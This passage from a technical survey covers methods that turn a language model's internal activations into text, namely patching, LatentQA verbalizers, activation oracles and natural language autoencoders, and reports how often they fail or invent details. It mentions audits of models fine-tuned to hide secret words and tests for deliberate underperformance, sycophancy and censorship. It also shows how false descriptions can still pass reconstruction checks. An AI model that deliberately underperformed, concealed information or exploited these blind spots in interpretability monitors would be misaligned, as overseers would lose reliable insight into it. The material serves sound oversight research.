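Activations from the first two layers of Vicuna 13B, an open model, produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. Layer 4 produced a description of a title held by female sovereigns, and layer 6 produced one of Diana, Princess of Wales, with the dates 1961–1997. This suggests that the model combines the words of the name over its first few layers.

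Given a company's name, the method also found the chief executive 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a probe, and it was significantly better on six of twelve such tasks. However, the scoring was generous to the method, because the researchers tried every layer of the receiving run and accepted the answer if any attempt contained it, while the probe had one guess.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the placeholder can add information. For example, the activation may only identify Diana, and the later layers may supply her dates.

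Untrained translators can also write nonsense, as in the couplet example, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained the receiving model, or verbalizer, in *LatentQA*. Their data pair activations from a conversation with questions whose answers follow from an instruction in it. In one example, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. For some examples, they withheld the activations at the instruction itself so that the verbalizer could not simply repeat it. They report that the verbalizer beat GPT-4 by 10.8 percentage points at working out hidden instructions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists how well the learned translation generalises as one of the method's open problems.

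Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples of three kinds. They reused the LatentQA questions, turned seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, and had the verbalizer predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received. They call the result an activation oracle. Its prompt contains one placeholder for each activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

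h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). This scaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, which may differ greatly in length.

The researchers trained each oracle on activations from an ordinary model, then used it on fine-tuned copies of that model. On copies trained to hint at a secret word without using it, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, it matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind.

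### Two ways to be right without reading the model

Anyone who had read the conversation about quantum paradoxes could answer the question about it, so a verbalizer could answer by recovering the conversation's words from the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this text inversion. Activation oracles are especially prone to it because the task in about 600,000 of their training examples is to produce nearby words. If a model's written reasoning mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about it, the oracle may only have recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic".

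A verbalizer may also answer from its own knowledge. Qwen3, a Chinese model, has learned facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and other politically sensitive subjects that it denies or refuses to discuss. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect this censorship from the model's activations. The oracle detected it in five of nine attempts when given the activations and in seven of nine when given none. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it had already learned the facts, and fine-tuning had apparently made it more likely to discuss them.

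Answers produced in these ways may be true, but they are not specific to the target (the model that produced the activations), because the verbalizer could give the same answers for any model that had read the same text.

### Testing for privileged information

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for both problems. Privileged information is what researchers can learn from a model's internal state but not from its input or by prompting it. An early version of the paper appeared in September 2025, before activation oracles, so it covers patching and the LatentQA method.

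The first experiment used six kinds of factual question that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as what the currency is of a country named in the input. The verbalizer received activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while a plain copy of Llama received the input as text. In a second experiment, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15, then gave a plain copy of Llama only the reconstruction. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

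| Question | LatentQA verbalizer | Llama with the input text | Llama with reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Food's country of origin | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Product's maker | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

Access to the activations gave the verbalizer no advantage on average. It scored seven or eight points higher than plain Llama on athletes, but plain Llama tends to write longer answers and may have run out of tokens. Patching averaged 38% with one attempt for every layer of the receiving model, and about 10% with a single attempt from layer 15.

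The reconstruction result shows that the activations preserve enough of the input for text inversion to work. A verbalizer that scores high on these questions could therefore be using text inversion, though the result doesn't prove that verbalizers do.

Li and colleagues then gave the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They made up people with six attributes each, including a country of origin and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on biographies of them and interviews with them. They called the dataset PersonaQA and made three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the cultural associations of the names. In the second, they shuffled the attributes between people, and in the third, both the names and the attributes were fantasy words. The target read a person's name, and the verbalizer had to give the attributes. These are averages over the six attributes:

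| Version | Llama with the name as text | Patching | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first version, the LatentQA verbalizer scored about twice as high as plain Llama, but shuffling the attributes removed nearly all of the advantage. The verbalizer had probably been guessing from the names too, rather than reading the target's knowledge, and was better at giving short answers. When the researchers gave it activations from the target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Patching's 12% came mostly from favourite sports and board games, which have few plausible answers, so many attempts will often include the right one.

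The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret, because the target may have learned a person's favourite food without representing it in the activations for the name. A linear probe averaged 25% on a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, which suggests that the activations contained some of the information.

The researchers also trained a verbalizer on facts about the fantasy people before its LatentQA training. It averaged 24% when the target had learned the same facts, and 27% when the target was an ordinary Llama that had not. A faithful translator would have found no such facts in the ordinary Llama. Lucky guesses may explain part of the 27%, but not why the verbalizer did just as well when the target hadn't learned the facts.

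### Comparing the verbalizer with a reader

These experiments suggest a simple control:

gain = accuracy with the activations − accuracy with the input text alone

On the six factual questions, the average gain is 64 − 64 = 0. A verbalizer's score is evidence of insight into the target only where the gain is positive, because the text alone explains the rest of the score.

The reader must be as good at the task as the verbalizer. The gain was about 18 points in the first version of PersonaQA but about two in the shuffled version. For a fair comparison, the reader therefore needs the same base model, question-answering training and number of attempts as the verbalizer.

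A text-only baseline should see all the text that the target model has read. In one test, Jakkli and colleagues asked why a model had changed course in its reasoning, with four answers to choose from. The oracle chose correctly on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a model that saw the same tokens as text. But those tokens were little more than a punctuation mark and the word "Wait", while the activations could also carry information from everything before them.

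The wording of the question affects scores too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their natural language autoencoder's verbalizer on the LatentQA questions to act as an oracle. Simple rewording raised or lowered its scores by about 10 points. In a test of whether Claude was deliberately underperforming, for example, they could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or ask whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern. The second question contains a possible answer, which the oracle can repeat without finding it in the activation. If other oracles are as sensitive, a lead of seven or eight points on one wording is weak evidence, and researchers should compare the verbalizer and the reader on several wordings.

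A still stronger control keeps the text the same and changes the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to conceal a word. At positions where the input text was identical for all three, the same verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy. Only the target had changed, so neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference.

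### How activation oracles do on these controls

Karvonen and colleagues built a version of PersonaQA with shuffled attributes. The target's input was only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle had never been given activations from a model trained on these people's attributes. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Neither the input nor the oracle's training contained the answers, so these results are evidence that oracles can extract information specific to the target from its activations.

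Most of the answers were still wrong, and it is unclear how well a perfect oracle could do. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not represent the facts reliably. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess when they have little information, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

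The oracle also succeeded when Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations. It reported thoughts of the sea and adventure while the model's text was still almost unchanged, and a language model given the text detected nothing unusual. But a signal added on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally.

The oracle failed a test that used natural differences. The researchers gave a model logic and maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They made the model process identical words in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs. It reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete and 57% when it was not.

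Vague answers also make evaluation harder. In another test, about half of the oracle's answers were generic. For example, it said that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true at some point in most maths problems. More specific answers were sometimes wrong. For a problem about arranging plates, the oracle answered that the model was considering the letters in "BANANA".

### Building better oracles

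Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these faults, starting with the training questions. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the target's activations on that text might contain the answer. This discourages text inversion and gives each question an answer that the target's later reasoning supports. They also fed the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one, used text written by the target for the word-prediction task, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

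To measure the effect, they released AObench, a set of eleven evaluations. Some ask the oracle to predict what the target will do, such as which answer it would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning. Others measure whether the oracle's answers are vague or invented. The overall score, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing the LatentQA questions alone raised it to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal but say the oracle is much more pleasant to use, with more specific answers and fewer invented details. It still invents details often, although repeated sampling gives some indication of which answers to trust.

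AObench also shows that accuracy can understate an oracle's ability to read activations. An oracle may answer "no" to nearly every question and still assign "yes" a higher probability when it is correct than when it is wrong. On one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, but its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.83. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from a bad threshold rather than an inability to read the activations.

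In one AObench evaluation, the oracle receives activations for identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and the evaluation checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that only recovers those tokens will fail. But an activation also contains some information about the earlier text, so an oracle could pass by recovering that text, without learning anything specific to the target.

The results on the text-only control are mixed. The researchers asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning and scored the answers out of five. The original oracle scored 1.26 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. This was better than the target model, which read the full text but lacked the oracle's training. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues gave a model that training, with all the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle.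 They are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence.

The reader in that comparison was a copy of the target, so it could compute similar activations as it read. If such a reader always matched the oracle, the oracle would be no more useful than the reader for monitoring, but it could still show whether a particular activation contains a fact, or help to audit a different model.

### Reconstructing the text before answering

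In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used a method called AVPO, which makes text inversion a separate, visible step instead of trying to prevent it. One model, the inverter, reconstructs a passage from the activation of its last token, without seeing any question. Another model, which they do not train, then answers questions using only the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reconstruction already contained the mistake.

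After training the inverter to copy passages, the researchers had it write eight reconstructions of each passage. They scored each reconstruction on how well it supported answers about the passage's main point and details, and on whether it had the right names and numbers. They then trained the inverter to prefer the higher-scoring reconstructions, and repeated the process for several rounds.

On passages of up to 64 tokens, the best version for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.624 out of 1. The strongest earlier method scored 0.492, the LatentQA verbalizer 0.475 and the activation oracle 0.423. The method also invented fewer details. On summaries of medical cases, it gave a false patient name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for the verbalizers that answer questions directly. It gave the right name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving names out.

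The preference training raised the share of outputs dominated by repeated phrases from 1.5% to 36.6% in the best version. On the medical summaries, it also reduced how often a version that used Llama itself as the inverter identified the patient's sex, from 96% to 70%. The answering model also scored 70% with no text at all, so the reconstructions no longer helped with this question.

AVPO makes it easier to see where an answer came from, but the second model can still fill gaps with its own knowledge. Zhao and colleagues score every answer against the source passage, so their results measure how much of the input the method recovers, and a reader who has the passage scores better by definition. The scoring would also penalise a faithful translation of a model's mistake, such as Claude's belief that a user's first language was Russian.

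## Natural language autoencoders: testing a description by rebuilding the activation

Researchers train activation oracles mostly on questions whose answers they can take from the text, whereas they train a natural language autoencoder (NLA) mostly without such answers. The NLA's verbalizer describes an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Anthropic counts a description as good if the reconstructed vector is close to the original, and that distance can be measured without knowing what the activation encodes.

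### Training the two models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the model they want to study. The first copy stays unchanged and supplies the activations. For the Claude models, these came from a layer two thirds of the way through.

The second copy becomes the verbalizer. It takes a fixed prompt for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and generates four or five short passages. The third copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one being studied. It processes the description, and a learned matrix and offset convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

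In a first stage called the warm start, both models train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. The researchers asked Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, with a focus on what it must be "thinking about" where the text stops. For a passage about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's list began with the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to write such lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. The lists are guesses about what a model represents, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

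The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns to favour those that earn more reward. At each step, the researchers:

1. collect a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each;
2. have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, then adjust it to bring its vectors closer to the originals;
3. adjust the verbalizer so that descriptions with small errors become more likely.

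The verbalizer learns only from the score of each whole description, because the training algorithm can't trace an error back through a choice of words. It could trace errors back through messages in the driving game because those messages were vectors.

Nothing in that score favours readable text. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when the verbalizer drifts away from its style after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it to maximise

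−log(error) − β · D(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in belief matching, applied here to the verbalizer's probabilities for its next words. β sets the strength of the penalty. The warm start also matters, because in some early runs without it, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, independently developed a very similar method for the open model Qwen3-8B. The main difference is the warm start, which used LatentQA questions and nearby-word prediction instead of summaries.

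### The score, worked by hand

Let h be an activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ the reconstructor's estimate of it. The training loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

This number is hard to interpret alone, because if all the activations are close together, even a constant guess will have a small error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares L with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

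FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Suppose that activations have only two entries and there are just four texts (invented figures):

| Text | Activation | Description | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme about a rabbit | (1, 0) | "children's verse" | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Rhyme about a mouse | (0.28, 0.96) | "children's verse" | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Train timetable | (−1, 0) | "a timetable" | (−0.8, −0.6) |
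| Bus timetable | (−0.28, −0.96) | "a timetable" | (−0.8, −0.6) |

The squared error in the first row is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and the other rows give the same result. The mean of the four activations is (0, 0) and each activation has length 1, so always guessing the mean gives a squared error of 1. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.40/1 = 0.60.

A more specific description should give a more accurate reconstruction. If the reconstructor turns "children's verse about a rabbit" into (0.96, 0.28), the error in the first row falls to 0.0016 + 0.0784 = 0.08. If the other three descriptions improved equally, the FVE would be 0.92.

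But the score doesn't depend on what the words mean to a reader. If the verbalizer called both rhymes "a timetable" and both timetables "children's verse", and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the FVE would still be 0.60. A reconstructor trained on ordinary descriptions would expose the swap. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) compares scores from the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer with scores from an independent one.

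Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

FVE is based on squared distance, so a fact that moves the activation only slightly adds little to the score, even if later layers depend on it. An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not mean that a description covers 70% of what the activation encodes.

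Chalnev reports cosine similarity, which reached about 0.8. This is not directly comparable with the other group's FVE, because FVE also depends on the mean of the activations. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an error of 0.4, as in the table. The FVE there is 0.60 because the mean is (0, 0), and guessing it would have an error of 1. If the activations clustered around a mean of length 0.6, guessing the mean would have an error of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and the FVE would be 1 − 0.4/0.64, or about 0.38.

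### Why reconstruction looked like a promising test

Researchers can score reconstruction on any activation, without labels or a property or question chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this is especially useful early in an audit, when researchers have only vague ideas about why a model acted as it did. They doubt, for example, that anyone studying the English messages that Claude answered in Russian would have thought to ask whether Claude saw the user as Russian. They also give more weight to an unprompted description, since no question has suggested an answer.

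The score should also expose omissions. If a description leaves out something the activation encodes, the reconstructor has to guess that part, so its error should rise. In the example above, leaving out the rabbit raised the error from 0.08 to 0.40.

Chalnev's results show that descriptions can still have large omissions. Chalnev generated descriptions for 1,000 activations and turned each description back into a vector. The closest match was the correct activation 95.7% of the time. But when the activation came from the end of an unfinished sum such as "4 * 7 =", the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. A linear probe at the same position identified the first digit of the answer every time on problems of medium difficulty, so the activation contained information that the descriptions left out. Chalnev trained for only 4,000 steps, and a longer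 run might have done better.

The score can also fail to reward a true and informative description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, so its informativeness is log 2, or about 0.69. But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better in either case, so the description "horizontal" doesn't improve the score.

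### Five tasks with known answers

Because FVE doesn't measure whether the text is useful to a reader, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on five tasks where the context shows what an activation is likely to encode. A grader tries to recover that information from the descriptions. The tasks include classification and Safety Sandbagging, which concerns deliberate underperformance. The researchers ran all five at several points in training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

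Scores improved on every task, though some gains were small. On classification, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% before reinforcement learning to 86% after it. The researchers suggest that the activation may lack the remaining information, that the test may be noisy, or that some of the information may be hard to put into words.

FVE was also a poor guide to which model's descriptions would score best. Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than both Haiku models throughout training but scored best on four of the five tasks. The researchers caution that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

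Since high scores don't require access to the activation, the researchers use them mainly to track progress within a training run. Even then, a higher score might come from better hints about the general topic. Lek and colleagues tested for this by retraining NLAs on three open models and giving a reader model mismatched descriptions. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic but different answers to "Who lent the book?" They measured

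separation = log( p(right answer | matching description) / p(right answer | other text's description) )

A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores 0. After the warm start, the average separation was roughly 0.6 to 1.1, which means the matching description typically made the right answer two to three times as probable as the mismatched one did. Within a few hundred steps of reconstruction training, the separation rose to between 1.2 and 2.4, or a ratio of three to eleven. This is better evidence that reconstruction training adds specific information, although a verbalizer could also pass this test by copying the text.

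In Anthropic's training, the descriptions could not copy the whole input, because they were under 500 tokens and the activations came from longer texts. But they sometimes quote sentences from the input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that more training could make this worse.

### How often the descriptions are false

NLAs make other mistakes like the white jacket in the description of the couplet. To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that could be checked against that text, judge whether each was true, and sort them by specificity. Haiku was generally reliable but sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

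One of the texts was about Korean historical records. A description might claim that its theme was the Joseon dynasty, that it mentioned a figure named Jungjong, or that it contained a particular quotation. The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that did not appear in the text. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes, and they trust a specific claim more when it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

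False claims were common throughout training, at a roughly constant rate, and writing quality fell steadily. In informal experiments, basing the reward on the error itself rather than its logarithm gave much better writing at the same FVE. Descriptions of quite different quality can therefore rebuild activations equally well.

Lek and colleagues found even less reassuring results on open models. In descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a reader model using only these descriptions answered 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly and picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported or contradicted claims rose by up to 11 percentage points during training, both as a share of all claims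 and as a share of the descriptions' text.

These figures may overstate how often the descriptions misrepresent the activation, because the grader checked each claim only against the source text. The two groups also used different models and graders, which may explain why only one saw the rate rise.

### Deleting one claim at a time

If false claims contribute nothing to the reconstruction, the reconstructor could help identify them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims from a description and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the description is "children's verse about a rabbit, with a white jacket". Deleting "about a rabbit" raises the error from 0.08 to 0.40, while deleting "with a white jacket" might leave it at 0.08.

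On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But the results for individual descriptions were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. One reason may be that descriptions repeat claims. The description of the couplet mentioned a rabbit in several passages, so deleting one mention would remove little information, even though the claim was true.

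Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor may respond to how close a claim is to the right subject, rather than to whether it is true. A false claim about a Korean king still points towards Korean history, so it can help the reconstructor. On this view, true claims help most because they tend to be closest to the subject. Šekrst and Geld also note that the rate of confabulation stayed constant. If training penalised false claims more than true ones, that rate should have fallen, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected.

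All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test provides no direct evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an activation that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is described as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those words to rebuild the activation, in which case the explanation could be false without affecting the score. Researchers could test the explanation by changing the activation and checking whether the model becomes blunter.

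As with activation oracles, even a correct explanation may be the verbalizer's own inference. If the activation encodes the numbers in a sum, for example, the verbalizer could add them and report a total that the original model had not yet worked out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able to do this than a model that reads the whole transcript, because the verbalizer receives only one activation. Researchers could also train a linear probe to predict the total from the same activation. If the probe did no better than on a control task, the verbalizer's report would be suspect, though the model might still encode the total in a form that a linear probe can't read.

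## How false descriptions pass the rebuilding test

An NLA gets a high score whenever the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from its description, whether or not the description is true. Four experiments from 2026 tested how false a description can be and still score well.

### Training an NLA on false descriptions

During the warm start, an NLA learns to imitate summaries that Claude wrote. Denamganaï describes the main result of an experiment in which researchers changed those summaries but kept nearly everything else in Anthropic's training code the same. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. With ordinary summaries, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 in Anthropic's run.

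They first added one sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added it to its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. A sentence that appears in every description doesn't help the reconstructor tell which activation to rebuild, and it uses some of the 150 tokens each description is allowed.

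Next, they asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to remove. One summary compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6%. By the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it, one of them in reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for it.

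These results suggest that an NLA will not keep an opinion just because it appeared in the NLA's training summaries. But the opinion disappeared because it didn't help the reconstructor, and a false claim can help if it varies with the text.

In a test of this, Claude was asked to work out what a model would need to know to predict the next words, and then to write something related but entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude's summary falsely traced them to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages, but correctly gave "wheat" as the last word of the text.

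After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in each NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts:

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when rebuilding from Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

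The NLA that started from false summaries still made claims that were more than 99% false, yet it rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions very slightly more accurate but made the ordinary NLA's much less accurate.

Both NLAs were much less accurate than the one Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6. In that NLA's descriptions, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% about named things and 24% about details. Although it was the most accurate of the three, its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the least accurate NLA. The experiment's results may not hold for larger models, since it covered one small model and a small set of documents.

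### What the reconstructor learns from a false description

False descriptions can pass the test partly because of what they say about the text's last token, which is where the activation comes from. Claude nearly always quoted this token correctly, even when everything else in the summary was false. A description usually ends with a paragraph about the token. Removing this paragraph severely damages the reconstruction, while removing the two before it makes little difference. An NLA trained on summaries that contained only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The score therefore depends little on whether the rest of the description is true.

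One test passage recommended exercises to do after using a training machine and broke off at "a manual exer". Both NLAs correctly reported that the text ended in "exer". The NLA trained on false summaries described the passage as a book on designing exercise programmes, and the ordinary one described it as marketing for rehabilitation exercise. Most of the other details in both descriptions were wrong.

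False claims can also carry information. If a verbalizer mentions Portuguese fishing villages whenever a text is about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for. Lek and colleagues give an example from a Qwen NLA. In the source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are false, but the description correctly conveys that the text reveals someone's real name, and "Ellzell" ends like "Grizzell".

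In a quick follow-up to the Carthage experiments, one of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of summarising it. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when it received the real tokens, but the verbalizer was very bad at producing them, and the two together scored only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, but by then the verbalizer was writing new passages in the style of the original. For a text about paleo diet recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook and broke off at "macaron", the text's last token. Ordinary summaries, false summaries and imitations of the text all scored almost the same.

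### Changing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims, using an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. One language model picked out the most noticeable specific claims in each description, and another replaced one of them with a false alternative, leaving the rest unchanged. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from both the original and the altered description.

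Dingeto scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the real activation, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. For a description z and a version z′ with one changed claim, the dependence on that claim is

drop = score(z) − score(z′)

The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average, so the reconstructions were good. But few of the 1,517 claims made much difference:

| Smallest drop that counts | Share of claims | 95% interval |
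|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

At the middle threshold, the reconstruction depended on only about 32 of the 1,517 claims. The other claims may be true, but false versions of them would have scored about as well, so a high score is no evidence for them.

The true share is probably higher than 2%, because the reconstructor isn't very sensitive to individual facts. In a control test, a similar method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test on specific claims were equally insensitive, a measured 2.1% would correspond to a true share of about 7.5%. Repeated claims could hide more cases, as in the earlier deletion test.

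The opposite error is also easy to make. Dingeto first tried an editing model that often rewrote the words around a claim as well as the claim. Only 68.4% of its edits were valid, and the extra changes made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

The overall subject of a description mattered much more than any one detail. The score stayed at 0.75 when a model paraphrased the description, but fell to 0.04 when Dingeto masked all the content words. Many details may also be missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts about the text only 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for its general meaning. When a verbalizer names a person or a product, the name may therefore be a guess.

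Another experiment seems to contradict this. A researcher working with Qwen3.6-27B replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in each description with others of the same kind, and FVE fell by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topic and style but keeping those details reduced it by only 0.072. On NLAs released by Anthropic, the reductions were 0.394 and 0.103. Yet about 90% of the specific claims in the Qwen3.6 descriptions had no support in the text.

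The two results are compatible if specific details help the reconstructor mainly by indicating the subject. In one description, the researcher changed "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" to "Austin". The original names suggest mapping software and Microsoft, even if the text mentions neither. If only one such name changes, the others still indicate the original subject, but if they all change, the description suggests a different subject.

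### Usefulness and false claims increase together

Lek and colleagues asked whether a description can become more useful while becoming less accurate. Besides the questions and continuations described earlier, their reader model had to predict from each description whether the original model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. These are the results, in percent, for four NLAs that Anthropic released and three that Lek and colleagues trained with the same method:

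| NLA | Questions about the text | Continuation | Behaviour (F1) | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of description in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, released | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, released | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |
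| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 44.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 41.5 |

The descriptions can be this useful because many of the questions depend on general features of the text, such as its topic, sentiment, language or tense. A description with invented names and quotations can still get these right.

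To follow the decline in quality during training, Lek and colleagues combined two measurements into an index. R(t) is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted at step t, D(t) is the number of writing defects per description, and step 0 is the end of the warm start:

I(t) = ½ × [ R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0) ]

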